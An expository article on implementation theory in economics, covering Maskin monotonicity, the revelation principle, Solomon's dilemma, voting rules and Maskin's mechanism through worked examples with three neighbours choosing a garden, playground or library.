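# Implementation theory: which outcomes a designer can make into equilibria by changing the rules or endowments of a game

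## What a designer controls and what counts as success

Implementation theory, a part of economics and game theory, studies how a designer can bring about an outcome that they cannot simply order. The players know things the designer does not, and each acts in their own interest. A government choosing which public works to fund does not know how much citizens value them, and an auctioneer does not know which bidder values a painting most. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, points out that with this knowledge the government could just pass a law and the auctioneer could give the painting to that bidder. Without it, the designer has to set rules under which the players' own choices reveal the information and lead to the outcome the designer wants.

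### Where the question came from

In the 1930s, Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that central planners could match free markets and perhaps beat them, while Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied it. Hayek's 1945 article treated the dispute as a problem about knowledge. No one person has all the facts about what people want and can do, so an economic system is, among other things, a way of collecting scattered information.

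According to Maskin, Leonid Hurwicz found the debate frustrating because neither side had defined terms such as "decentralization" or had the mathematics to settle anything. He responded with two papers, in 1960 and 1972, and *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) dates the birth of the field to them. The 1960 paper treats any institution, such as a market or a central plan, as a communication system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome. *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018) stresses that this let Hurwicz separate the institution from the environment, his term for what people own, want and can produce. He could then start from the results he wanted and look for an institution to produce them, whereas earlier economists had mostly taken the institution as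 given.

The 1972 paper added incentive compatibility, the requirement that telling the truth be in each participant's interest. Hurwicz also proved there that no mechanism in a standard exchange economy can make honesty always the best strategy for each participant, leave nobody worse off for taking part, and realize all the gains from trade.

In 1977 Eric Maskin circulated a working paper, published in 1999, on when a designer can eliminate every unwanted equilibrium. Hurwicz, Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics "for having laid the foundations of mechanism design theory" (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel 2007*). V. N. Burkov began a separate Soviet line of work on similar problems in 1969. According to Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, the two schools did not cite each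 other in their early years.

### Three neighbours and three options

Suppose a town council must turn an empty lot into a garden, a playground or a library. These three possible outcomes form the set A. The choice affects three neighbours, Ann, Ben and Cara. A state, written θ, describes all the facts the council does not know, which here are the neighbours' rankings of the outcomes. The council knows that the true state is one of three, and in each it wants the outcome that two of the three neighbours rank first.

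| State | Ann's ranking | Ben's ranking | Cara's ranking | Council wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | garden, playground, library | garden, library, playground | playground, library, garden | garden |
| 2 | garden, playground, library | playground, garden, library | playground, library, garden | playground |
| 3 | playground, garden, library | garden, library, playground | playground, library, garden | playground |

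The last column is a social choice rule, F, which lists the outcomes the designer wants in each state. Because this rule lists only one outcome per state, it is also a social choice function.

Ann, Ben and Cara know the true state, an assumption economists call complete information, but the designer does not. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, gives an example. A home owner and a builder both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but a court cannot verify it. The owner and builder can write their own contract for the court to enforce, so the designer need not be a third person.

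A mechanism is a set of rules that specifies the messages or actions open to each player and the outcome that follows from each combination. In an ordinary vote, for example, each neighbour writes down one option. An option with two or more votes wins, and if all three votes differ, the council builds the garden. A mechanism and the players' preferences together form a game, so the same vote is a different game in each state.

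A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing only their own. In state 1, it is an equilibrium for everyone to write their favourite. Ann and Ben write "garden" and get what they most want, while Cara writes "playground" and cannot change the result alone. It is also an equilibrium for all three to write "library", because anyone who switches is outvoted by the other two. The library then wins even though nobody ranks it first and Ann ranks it last.

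A dominant strategy is stronger because it must be at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do. In states 1 and 2, writing "garden" is dominant for Ann, since a three-way split also gives her the garden. Cara has no dominant strategy because her best choice depends on what the others write. If they write "garden" and "playground", she should write "playground"; if they write "garden" and "library", she should write "library". In each case, any other choice would produce the garden, her last choice.

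Mechanisms that give every player a dominant strategy are useful to a designer because players do not have to guess what the others will do, but few such mechanisms exist. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) proved that if a voting rule can produce at least three outcomes and voters may hold any strict ranking, honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone only when the rule is a dictatorship, which always picks one fixed voter's favorite of the possible outcomes. Much of the theory therefore uses Nash equilibrium, which only requires each player's strategy to be a best response to what the others do, but assumes that players correctly anticipate the others' strategies.

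### Truth as one equilibrium among several

The revelation principle is the standard way to narrow down the enormous number of conceivable mechanisms. Under this principle, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the outcome of a truthful equilibrium in a direct mechanism, in which players only report their private information. Gibbard gave the first version in 1973, and several economists extended it over the following years.

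To prove this, let m(t) be the message that a player with information t sends in some equilibrium of a mechanism. Suppose a clerk now asks each player for t and sends m(t) on their behalf. If a player reports t′ instead, the clerk sends m(t′). The player could have sent m(t′) in the original game and would not have gained by it, so they don't gain by lying to the clerk either. In the neighbours' vote, the clerk asks each person for a ranking and casts a ballot for the option ranked first. Honest reporting is an equilibrium in all three states and leads to the outcome the council wants.

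Truthful reports are not the only equilibrium. Suppose that in state 1 Ann reports her state 3 ranking and Ben reports his state 2 ranking. Both rankings put the playground first, so the clerk casts three ballots for it, and neither Ann nor Ben can bring back the garden alone. The revelation principle guarantees that truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the new mechanism but does not determine what other equilibria it has.

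The gap is wider when players know each other's preferences, because the designer can then ask every player for the whole state. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, describe the obvious scheme for three or more players, in which the designer carries out the rule for whatever state the players agree on and ignores a lone dissenter. If the others are telling the truth, a liar changes nothing, so telling the truth is an equilibrium. With two players, the designer can't tell which one is the dissenter. The argument for three or more players doesn't depend on what the rule is, so telling the truth would be an equilibrium even if the council wanted the outcome everybody hates.

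By the same reasoning, unanimous lies are also equilibria. If all three neighbours report state 2 when the true state is 1, they get a playground, and no one neighbour can change that by telling the truth.

Serrano suggests that players may be drawn to the truth because it is the natural thing to say. This is more plausible in the neighbours' case, where Ann and Ben both lose by lying, than when the designer and the players want different things. Suppose the council wants the library in state 1, say because it is cheap to run, and the garden in state 2. In state 1, Ann and Ben both prefer the garden to the library. If both report state 2, they get the garden, and neither would want to switch back to the truth because that would restore the library, so they will probably settle on the lying equilibrium.

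Partial implementation means that in every state some equilibrium gives a desired outcome, though others may not. Full implementation means that in every state the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the outcomes the rule selects. If h is the function that turns messages into outcomes and N(θ) is the set of equilibria in state θ, full implementation is the requirement

h(N(θ)) = F(θ) for every state θ.

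With three or more fully informed players, the lone-dissenter scheme partially implements every social choice function. Partial implementation therefore can't distinguish between these functions, so work on complete information concentrates on full implementation. Weak implementation, an intermediate notion, differs from full implementation only when the rule lists several outcomes for a state. If the council would be equally happy with a garden or a library, full implementation requires that each be an equilibrium outcome, while weak implementation requires only that an equilibrium exist and that none lead to the playground. Maskin and Sjostrom note that weakly implementing a rule amounts to fully implementing a narrower rule contained in it.

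Novikov describes the same choice in terms of the designer's optimism. In the Russian school, a designer may judge a set of rules by the worst result among the game's solutions, or by the best, which assumes that players are benevolent when they are indifferent. Partial implementation corresponds to judging by the best result and full implementation to judging by the worst.

Full implementation is sometimes easy. If the council could rule out state 3, it could let Ben choose between the garden and the playground. He would choose correctly in the two remaining states, but in state 3 he would wrongly choose the garden. Maskin and Sjostrom note that, in general, the task gets easier as the set of possible states shrinks. The council can succeed even with all three states, because its rule meets the conditions in Maskin's theorem. The central condition is monotonicity, which requires a selected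 outcome to stay selected in any state where it has not fallen in anyone's ranking.

### Four means of control

So far the council has been free to write the whole game, but many designers can only adjust a game that already exists. Suppose an old by-law fixes the voting rules, and the council knows that the state is 1, so it wants the garden.

The designer might remove an action. Removing "library" from the ballot eliminates the equilibrium in which everyone votes for the library but leaves the one in which everyone votes for the playground.

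To deal with that, the council might promise to pay Ann if she votes for the garden while the other two vote for the playground. "All playground" is then no longer an equilibrium, because Ann would switch to collect the money. Ben would then vote for the garden too, because his vote would make his favourite win. Checking all eight possible combinations of votes shows that the garden wins in every remaining equilibrium. The council pays nothing in any of them, because Ben's vote for the garden means the condition for payment isn't met.

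The council could also change endowments, meaning what players hold before play. Suppose a ballot for the playground costs two tokens, a ballot for the garden costs one, and each neighbour starts with two. If the council moves one token from Ann and one from Ben to Cara, the total stays at six, but Ann and Ben can now vote only for the garden.

Each of these steps is either an elimination, which stops an outcome from being an equilibrium, or a construction, which turns an outcome into one. The steps depend on the council being right about the state. If the true state were 2, the promise to Ann would be a mistake, because "all garden" would still be an equilibrium, and in another equilibrium the council would get the playground it wants in that state but have to pay Ann.

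| Means of control | What stays fixed | What the designer knows about preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Write the whole game | The possible outcomes, the players' preferences and endowments | Only which states are possible; one game must work in all of them |
| Add or remove actions | The outcomes of the combinations that remain, and preferences | Usually everything |
| Promise payments | The actions and the outcomes they lead to | Often everything, sometimes only how likely each preference is |
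| Change endowments | The rules, the preferences and the total to be divided | Everything in some models, only the likelihoods in others |

The rows overlap. For example, a designer who writes the whole game can include payments among its outcomes. The fourth row is the furthest from Hurwicz's scheme, since he put endowments in the environment, among the facts that a designer takes as given. Novikov's school has its own, overlapping list (planning procedures, incentive schemes, constraints and information), though changing what players know is a different subject.

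### How hard a question is for a computer

Three neighbours voting on three options can produce 27 combinations of votes, few enough to check for equilibria by hand, but thirty neighbours can produce more than 200 trillion. Computer scientists sort such problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the input. Each class has an example problem about formulas built from true-or-false variables.

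- P holds the problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the input size, such as working out whether a formula is true once every variable has a value.
- NP holds those where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly: is there any setting of the variables that makes the formula true?
- coNP holds those where a "no" has such a proof: is the formula true under every setting? One failing setting refutes it.
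- The second level of the polynomial hierarchy includes problems that put one such question inside another: is there a setting of the first group of variables that makes the formula true whatever the values of the second group?
- PSPACE holds everything solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as the same kind of question with "there is" and "for every" alternating any number of times.

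Questions about games fit these patterns. One profitable switch is enough to show that a combination of actions is not an equilibrium, which is the coNP pattern. Asking whether a game has an equilibrium involves a "there is" followed by a "for every", because there must be a combination of actions such that, for every switch a player could make, that player would not gain.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives a typical hard problem in NP, finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a way to do this that is much faster than trying all the groups. Whether P and NP differ is still open, but nearly everyone expects that they do, and Aaronson (2026),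 in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability at 96%. "Hard" does not mean "takes exponential time", however. OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that testing whether some setting of a formula's variables makes it true takes time exponential in the number of variables. A hardness result for a game means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in the class, but it doesn't give a definite running time.

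## Monotonicity: the condition every Nash-implementable rule must meet

The council wants the garden in state 1 and the playground in state 2. It can get both only if some neighbour likes the garden less, relative to another option, in state 2 than in state 1. Otherwise, nobody would have a reason to deviate in state 2 from the equilibrium that produced the garden in state 1. Maskin's monotonicity condition states this requirement formally.

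For a player i, the lower contour set L_i(a, θ) contains every outcome that i ranks no higher than a in state θ, including a itself. Ben ranks the garden first in state 1, so his set for the garden contains all three options. In state 2 he ranks the playground above the garden, and the set shrinks to the garden and the library. When the set loses a member, a has fallen in that player's ranking. A rule F is monotonic if, for every outcome a and all states θ and θ′,

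if a ∈ F(θ) and L_i(a, θ) ⊆ L_i(a, θ′) for every player i, then a ∈ F(θ′).

A rule may drop an outcome only if that outcome has fallen in somebody's ranking. The council's rule meets this condition. The garden falls in Ben's ranking from state 1 to state 2 and in Ann's from state 1 to state 3. The playground falls in Ben's ranking from state 2 to state 1 and in Ann's from state 3 to state 1.

Suppose all three neighbours report state 1 when the true state is 2. Ben prefers the playground to the garden in state 2, so he would like to expose the lie. The council can safely let him ask for the playground, because he would have nothing to gain by asking if the true state were 1. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (2025) calls Ben the "whistle-blower" and the playground the "test allocation".

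### The proof

Take any mechanism that fully implements F, a state θ, and an outcome a in F(θ).

1. Because the mechanism fully implements F, some combination of messages, m, is a Nash equilibrium in state θ and leads to a.
2. Let player i's attainable set be the outcomes that i can reach by changing only their own message while the others keep to m. Since m is an equilibrium in θ, i ranks nothing in this set above a. The attainable set therefore lies inside L_i(a, θ).
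3. Now let the state change to θ′, and suppose a has not fallen for anyone, so that L_i(a, θ) ⊆ L_i(a, θ′) for every i. The attainable set depends on the rules and the others' messages, which have not changed, so it also lies inside L_i(a, θ′).
4. Nobody gains by deviating from m in θ′ either, so m is still an equilibrium and a is an equilibrium outcome. Full implementation allows only outcomes in F(θ′) as equilibrium outcomes there, so a ∈ F(θ′).

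*Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin 1999) proves that monotonicity is necessary for Nash implementation and that, with three or more players, monotonicity and a condition called no veto power are together sufficient. The necessity proof works for any number of players and any set of messages, so a more elaborate mechanism cannot remove the requirement. Step 4 relies on the ban on unwanted equilibria, so the requirement does not apply to partial implementation, which allows them. Under weak implementation, the rule must still contain a monotonic rule that selects at least one outcome in every state.

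In his Nobel lecture, Maskin gives an example of a rule that fails monotonicity. An energy authority must choose one fuel for Alice and Bob. Bob's ranking, from best to worst, is nuclear, oil, coal, gas in both states. Alice's is gas, oil, coal, nuclear in state 1 and gas, oil, nuclear, coal in state 2. The authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear power in state 2, which is understandable because Alice ranks nuclear power higher there. But gas is the only fuel she prefers to oil in either state, so any deviation from oil that benefits her in state 2 would also benefit her in state 1. Since Bob's ranking doesn't change, any equilibrium that yields oil in state 1 is also an equilibrium in state 2.

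### The judgement of Solomon

In the Bible, two women, here called Leah and Ruth, come to King Solomon, each claiming to be the mother of the same child. He threatens to cut the child in two. One woman begs him to give it to the other instead, and he awards it to the woman who begged. Serrano uses the following rankings of three outcomes and adds a fourth, death for everyone, which both women always rank last.

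| True mother | Leah's ranking | Ruth's ranking | Solomon wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leah | Leah gets the child, Ruth gets the child, cut | Ruth gets the child, cut, Leah gets the child | Leah gets the child |
| Ruth | Leah gets the child, cut, Ruth gets the child | Ruth gets the child, Leah gets the child, cut | Ruth gets the child |

Leah ranks the outcome "Leah gets the child" first in both rows. Ruth ranks it below the cut when she is the impostor and above the cut when she is the mother. So when the true mother changes from Leah to Ruth, this outcome stays first for Leah and rises for Ruth. Monotonicity then requires the rule to keep choosing it, but Solomon wants to give the child to Ruth. The rule "give the child to the true mother" therefore violates monotonicity, and no mechanism implements it in Nash equilibrium.

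A mother objects less than an impostor does to the other woman getting the child, because the mother mainly wants it to live. So any threat that would make Ruth accept an award to Leah when Ruth is lying would also make her accept it when she is the real mother.

The game Solomon announced is even worse, because its only equilibrium gives the child to the impostor. Each woman names the mother, and he follows them if they agree and cuts the child if they disagree. Suppose Leah is the mother. Ruth does best to name herself whatever Leah says, because she gets the child if Leah names her too, and otherwise the child is cut, which she prefers to Leah having the child. Leah expects this and names Ruth to save the child's life. The same reasoning applies when Ruth is the mother, so the game fully implements the rule "give the child to the impostor", which is monotonic.

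So far the biblical women play as the theory predicts. Solomon then breaks his own rules, which Serrano calls cheating. Artemov (2006), in *Imminent Nash Implementation as a Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma*, adds that the trick relied on the women being shortsighted. Had both known that he would change the rules, each would have named the other. The best-known later solutions change the problem by adding money and letting the women move in turn.

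### Which rules pass

| Rule | What it selects | Monotonic? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak Pareto | Every outcome for which no alternative is better for everybody | Always |
| Individually rational | Every outcome that nobody ranks below a fixed status quo | Always |
| King-maker | The favourite of each player except one, the king-maker | Always |
| Pareto | Every outcome for which no alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody | Yes without ties; no if every ranking, including ties, is possible |
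| Condorcet | The outcome that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote | Yes if every possible state has such an outcome |
| Plurality, Borda, Copeland | The outcome with the most first places, the most points for rank, or the most head-to-head wins | No, if there are three or more options and all strict rankings are possible |
| Competitive (Walrasian) | Allocations that market prices could bring about | Yes if they all lie in the interior of the feasible set |

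The weak Pareto rule satisfies monotonicity because an outcome b can become better than a for everybody only if a falls below b for the players who used to rank b no higher than a. But the rule does not narrow the choice much. In the neighbours' state 1, it selects all three options, including the library.

The king-maker rule is more selective, and *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) describes Maskin's simple mechanism for it. Player 1 names one of the other players as king, and the king picks the outcome. In equilibrium the king must pick a favourite, since a king who picked anything else would gain by switching. Each potential king's favourite is also an equilibrium outcome, because if player 1 names that player and all the other potential kings plan to pick the same outcome, player 1 gains nothing by naming someone else. Some of the others would be planning to pick an outcome that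 isn't their favourite, but Nash equilibrium allows this because they are never king.

A monotonic rule cannot guarantee Pareto optimality once ties are possible. Maskin and Sjostrom's short proof applies to the neighbours as follows. Suppose a monotonic rule selects the garden in state 1, where Cara prefers the playground. Now let Ann and Ben become indifferent between the two while Cara's ranking stays the same. The garden has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so the rule must still select it. But the playground is now better for Cara and no worse for the others, so a Pareto-optimal rule must drop the garden. The same construction works for any option the rule selects, unless everybody agrees on the best option.

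*Construction of Outcome Functions Guaranteeing Existence and Pareto Optimality of Nash Equilibria* (Schmeidler and Hurwicz, 1978) shows that, with more than two players, a mechanism without a dictator can have an equilibrium in every state and only Pareto-optimal equilibrium outcomes, provided that no player is indifferent between two outcomes or that only weak Pareto optimality is required.

If two players may hold any strict rankings, every Nash-implementable rule that is weakly Pareto optimal is dictatorial. For each outcome a, one of the players must be able to obtain a whatever message the other sends. Otherwise, some pair of messages leads to an outcome x from which neither player can obtain a by changing their own message. That pair would be an equilibrium when both rank a first and x second, which violates weak Pareto optimality. The same player must have this power over every outcome,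 because if Ann could always get the garden and Ben the playground, there would be no equilibrium when each wanted their own. That player can therefore always get any outcome, and so is a dictator. Alice and Bob's authority can implement some rules without a dictator only because it faces two possible states instead of every pair of strict rankings.

Voting rules based on counting tend to violate monotonicity because changes in how voters rank the other options can change the winner. The Borda count, with three options, gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Suppose three of five voters rank garden, library, playground and the other two rank playground, library, garden. The garden wins with 11 points against 10 for the library and 9 for the playground. If the first three voters now swap their second and third choices, the playground wins with 12 points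 to the garden's 11, although no voter ranks the garden lower than before.

Plurality voting fails monotonicity in a more familiar way. Suppose the garden has three first-place votes, the playground two and the library two. If the library's supporters then move the playground, their second choice, to the top, the playground beats the garden four to three, although no voter has ranked the garden lower. According to Maskin and Sjostrom, designers can't even weakly implement plurality, Borda or Copeland when there are three or more options.

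### One outcome in every state

Several of the monotonic rules may list more than one outcome for a state. But if the rule must choose exactly one outcome for each state, making it a social choice function, monotonicity is much more restrictive. When players may hold any strict ranking and the function can produce at least three outcomes, it must be a dictatorship to be monotonic.

The proof, which follows Serrano, needs two facts. First, if everybody ranks an option first, the function selects it. Some state leads to that option, and moving it to the top of every ranking doesn't lower it relative to any other option, so by monotonicity it is still selected. Second, when one player swaps two adjacent options, the choice either stays the same or moves from the one that fell to the one that rose.

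We start with all three neighbours ranking garden, playground, library, so the garden wins. We then raise the library step by step to the top of Ann's ranking, then Ben's, then Cara's. The library must win by the end, and the choice can change only when the library passes the garden in somebody's ranking. We assume the choice changes when this happens in Ben's ranking; the argument for Ann or Cara is the same. The first two rows below show the states just before and just after the change, with G, P and L standing for the options.

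| Row | Ann | Ben | Cara | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | L G P | G L P | G P L | garden |
| B | L G P | L G P | G P L | library |
| C | L P G | L G P | P G L | library |
| D | L P G | G L P | P G L | garden |
| E | P L G | G P L | P G L | garden |
| F | P L G | G P L | P L G | garden |

From B to C the library falls in nobody's ranking, so it still wins. From C to D Ben swaps the library and the garden in his ranking, so one of them wins in D. If the library won in D, it would also win in A, because it falls in nobody's ranking from D to A. It doesn't win in A, so the garden wins in D. The garden falls in nobody's ranking from D to E, so it wins in E too.

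From E to F, Cara swaps the garden and the library in her ranking, so again one of those two wins. The library can't win in F, because everybody there ranks the playground above it. If the library won, it would still win after Ben moved the playground to the top of his ranking, even though the playground would then be everybody's first choice. So the garden wins in F, although Ann and Cara both rank it last.

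The garden also wins in any other state where Ben ranks it first, because it cannot have fallen in anyone's ranking compared with F. Repeating the argument shows that for every option, someone can impose it by ranking it first. That person is always Ben, because if Cara could impose the playground, the function would have to select two outcomes whenever Ben ranked the garden first and Cara ranked the playground first.

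The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem has the same conclusion for functions that make honesty a dominant strategy, because on this set of states a function makes honesty dominant exactly when it is monotonic.

- Suppose honesty is dominant, and change the rankings one player at a time so that the chosen outcome a never falls. If the choice moved to c when Ann's ranking changed, honesty under her old ranking would mean that she ranked a above c. She would still do so under the new ranking, and would gain by reporting the old one.
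- Suppose instead that the function is monotonic, and that Ann gets a by being honest but could get b, which she prefers, by lying. Consider a third ranking with b first and a second. Compared with her true ranking a has not fallen, and compared with the lie b has not fallen, so the function would have to select both.

So a designer who must allow for every strict ranking and wants one outcome per state gains nothing by moving from dominant strategies to Nash equilibrium. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) gives a computer-checked derivation of the impossibility from Arrow's theorem, which rules out non-dictatorial ways of combining individual rankings into a social ranking under a few basic conditions.

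When preferences can include ties, only a constant function is monotonic. If a function selects a in one state and b in another, monotonicity requires it to select both in a state where everybody ranks them joint first, but a function can select only one outcome. Even a dictatorship fails, because the dictator may be indifferent.

With only two options and an odd number of voters, none of them indifferent, majority rule is monotonic and no voter gains by lying. Rules that may return several outcomes are also less constrained. *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* (2010) studies a different condition, which requires the chosen set to stay the same when unchosen options fall in voters' rankings. The Condorcet rule and several of its extensions meet this condition. It protects honest voters in a weaker sense, but it does not replace Maskin's condition for Nash implementation.

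### What the designer can rule out

Monotonicity is a condition on pairs of states, so a designer who can rule out a state has fewer pairs to check. A rule that is monotonic on a set of states is also monotonic on every subset, and a rule that violates monotonicity may satisfy it once the states that cause the violation are excluded.

The council's rule agrees with the Condorcet rule in all three of its states. *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (2021) proves that such rules are monotonic as long as every possible state has a Condorcet winner, because an option that beats every other by a majority still does so if it falls in nobody's ranking. Suppose we add a state in which Ann ranks garden, library, playground, Ben ranks playground, garden, library, and Cara ranks library, playground, garden. The garden beats the library, the library beats the playground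 and the playground beats the garden, so there is no winner. If the rule selects the garden here and Ann then swaps the library and the playground, the playground beats both alternatives. The rule must then drop the garden, although it has fallen in nobody's ranking. The rule fails in the same way if it selects the library or the playground.

The Borda count also satisfies monotonicity on some sets of states. *Nash implementable domains for the Borda count* (Puppe and Tasnádi, 2008) centers on sets of rankings formed by taking one ordering and repeatedly moving its first option to the end. With three options, voters might hold garden–playground–library, playground–library–garden or library–garden–playground, but none of the other three rankings. When an option climbs within such a set, no rival gains more points than it does. It is hard to imagine an electorate limited to these rankings,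 especially when there are many options. With ten options, the set contains 10 of about 3.6 million possible rankings.

Economic problems offer more natural restrictions. The competitive rule selects an allocation if, at some prices, it gives each consumer the best bundle they can afford by selling what they own, and total purchases equal supply. In an example from Serrano, one consumer starts with 3 and 9 units of two goods and the other with 9 and 3. If each values a bundle at the product of the two quantities, the goods trade one for one and both consumers end up with 6 units of each.

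In a second state the other consumer cares more about the first good and values a bundle at the square of the first quantity times the second. The rule now selects a different allocation. Monotonicity permits this because 6 and 6 has fallen below 7 and 5 in this consumer's ranking. A bundle of 7 and 5 is worth 35 against 36 in the first state, but 245 against 216 in the second. Honesty is still not a dominant strategy under this rule. In the first state this consumer could claim to be in the second, receive about 7.4 and 5.3 units, and value them at 39.4 instead of 36. Here Nash equilibrium does let the designer achieve something that dominant strategies cannot.

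The competitive rule can violate monotonicity when a consumer receives the economy's whole stock of a good. Suppose the economy holds 12 units of each of two goods, both priced at 1, and a consumer who owns 9 and 6 chooses 12 and 3. If her tastes change so that she would rather have 13 and 2, the old allocation is no longer competitive. But no feasible allocation gives her 13 units, so her ranking of the feasible allocations may be unchanged. If it is, monotonicity requires the rule to keep the old allocation.

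Serrano notes that the problem doesn't arise if everybody starts with some of each good and needs every good to survive. Alternatively, a designer can widen the competitive rule until it is monotonic. Maskin and Sjostrom report that the smallest such rule lets each consumer choose only among affordable bundles that the economy could supply.

For a single buyer and seller, monotonicity is often easy to satisfy. Suppose that a change of state always makes the buyer value an extra unit more at every point, or always less. Then, for any deal with some trade, the buyer now prefers a slightly larger or smaller deal that the buyer used to rank below it. Monotonicity therefore allows the rule to stop choosing the original deal. It constrains the rule only at outcomes with no trade.

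### Rankings without intensities

If two states have the same rankings, every lower contour set is the same in both, so a monotonic rule must select the same outcomes. Suppose that Ann and Ben each gain 1 from the garden rather than the playground, and that Cara gains 5 from the playground in one state and 1 in the other. A utilitarian council, which maximizes the sum of gains, would choose the playground in the first state and the garden in the second. The council can't implement this rule, because whether a player gains by switching strategies depends only on which outcome the player ranks higher, so every mechanism has the same equilibria in both states.

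Serrano shows that, under any equilibrium concept that depends only on rankings, an implementable rule must choose the same outcomes whenever everyone's rankings are the same. Replacing Nash equilibrium with a stricter concept of this kind therefore does not remove the limit. Monotonicity is a stronger condition, since the Borda count and Solomon's rule depend only on rankings but are not monotonic.

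Allowing lotteries as outcomes reveals something about how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, because Cara might turn down a guaranteed garden for a small chance of the playground. But doubling all her utilities wouldn't change her choices among lotteries, so the council still couldn't compare her gains with Ann's. Payments provide a common scale. If Cara would rather pay 50 for the playground than have the garden for free, a mechanism can use that preference because it is part of her ranking.

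## Building a mechanism whose equilibria are all desired

Monotonicity ensures that if the neighbours agree on a lie that leads to the wrong outcome, at least one of them would like to expose it. The council still needs a game in which that neighbour gains by objecting, nobody gains by objecting to the truth, and no other unwanted equilibria appear. Maskin designed such a game for three or more players. According to Corchón's *The Theory of Implementation* (2007), economists credit Maskin's paper as the first to make multiple equilibria part of the model instead of an afterthought.

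### Maskin's mechanism

Each of the n players announces an outcome, a state and a whole number from 1 to n. Call an outcome and a state a valid pair if F selects that outcome in that state. The mechanism's outcome then depends on how far the players agree.

1. Consensus: if everyone announces the same valid pair (a, θ), the designer carries out a.
2. Lone dissent: if everyone except player j announces the same valid pair (a, θ), player j gets the outcome they asked for, provided it belongs to L_j(a, θ). In other words, j must rank it no higher than a if the others are telling the truth. Otherwise the designer carries out a.
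3. Numbers: in every other case, the designer adds up the numbers and divides by n. The remainder picks the player whose outcome wins, with a remainder of 0 standing for player n.

Suppose the true state is 2, so the council wants the playground. Ann, player 1, ranks the garden first and the playground second. Ben and Cara, players 2 and 3, both rank the playground first. Each message below consists of an outcome, a state and a number.

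| Ann | Ben | Cara | What decides | Result | Who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garden, 1, 1 | garden, 1, 1 | garden, 1, 1 | Consensus | garden | Ben |
| garden, 1, 1 | playground, 2, 1 | garden, 1, 1 | Lone dissent | playground | Ann |
| garden, 3, 2 | playground, 2, 1 | garden, 1, 1 | Numbers (sum 4) | garden | Ben or Cara |
| garden, 3, 2 | playground, 2, 2 | garden, 1, 1 | Numbers (sum 5) | playground | Ann |
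| playground, 2, 1 | playground, 2, 1 | playground, 2, 1 | Consensus | playground | Nobody |

The first row shows the unanimous lie from the previous section, which Ben can break by asking for the playground. The council would refuse the same request from Cara. She ranks the playground first in both states, so the council would learn nothing from her request about which state is true.

In the middle rows, Ann and Ben can keep changing their numbers to beat each other. The last row is an equilibrium because only Ann wants something else, and the council would refuse her the garden, which she ranks above the playground in state 2.

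### Why monotonicity and no veto power are enough

The no-veto-power condition requires a rule to select any outcome that all players but one rank first. The council's rule meets this condition because it picks whatever two of the three neighbours rank first. Maskin and Sjostrom prove that with three or more players, Maskin's mechanism fully implements every rule that satisfies monotonicity and no veto power.

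One half of the proof shows that every desired outcome is an equilibrium outcome. Let θ be the true state and a an outcome in F(θ), and suppose everyone announces a and θ. A player j who dissents can obtain only outcomes in L_j(a, θ), none of which they prefer to a.

It remains to show that every equilibrium outcome is desired. There are three cases.

- Suppose an equilibrium has a consensus on (a, θ′), where θ′ may be a lie. Each player j could obtain anything in L_j(a, θ′) by dissenting. Since nobody wants to, each player ranks everything in that set no higher than a in the true state θ. So L_j(a, θ′) ⊆ L_j(a, θ) for every j, and monotonicity puts a in F(θ).
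- Suppose it has a lone dissenter. Any of the other players could break the agreement, choose a number that makes them the winner and name their favourite outcome. In equilibrium they don't want to, so they must all have a favourite already. All players but one therefore rank the result first, and no veto power puts it in F(θ).
- Suppose the numbers decide. Everyone could then win by changing their number, so everyone must already have a favourite, and no veto power applies again.

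The no-veto-power condition often holds automatically. When three or more people divide goods and each wants as much as possible, no two of them agree on the best division, so every choice rule satisfies the condition.

Voting rules, however, can violate no veto power. With four options and three voters, suppose one voter ranks the garden first and the playground last, while the other two rank the playground first and the garden second. Under the Borda count the garden wins with 10 points to the playground's 9, so one voter has blocked the favourite of the other two. If voters can rank options equally, no Pareto-optimal rule satisfies no veto power. For example, if Ann and Ben rank the garden and the playground joint first while Cara prefers the playground, no veto power requires the rule to select the garden, but Pareto optimality forbids it.

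### Awkward outcomes and the exact conditions

A rule can be implementable without satisfying no veto power. Suppose that the neighbours may hold any strict ranking, and consider a rule that Maskin constructed. It selects the garden or the playground, whichever a majority prefers, and it also selects the library if all three neighbours rank it first, so any one neighbour can veto the library. The rule is monotonic, but Maskin's mechanism does not implement it.

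In state X, Ann and Ben prefer the garden to the playground, while Cara prefers the playground to the garden and the garden to the library. The rule selects the garden in X. If Ann and Ben announce state X and the garden as the outcome, Cara can obtain the library by dissenting, because she ranks it below the garden in X.

Now suppose the true state is Y, in which Ann and Ben rank the library first and Cara ranks the playground first, the library second and the garden third. If Ann and Ben still announce the garden and X while Cara asks for the library, the library is chosen. Ann and Ben get their favourite, and Cara prefers the library to the garden, the only other outcome she can reach. So this is an equilibrium, but the rule does not select the library in Y.

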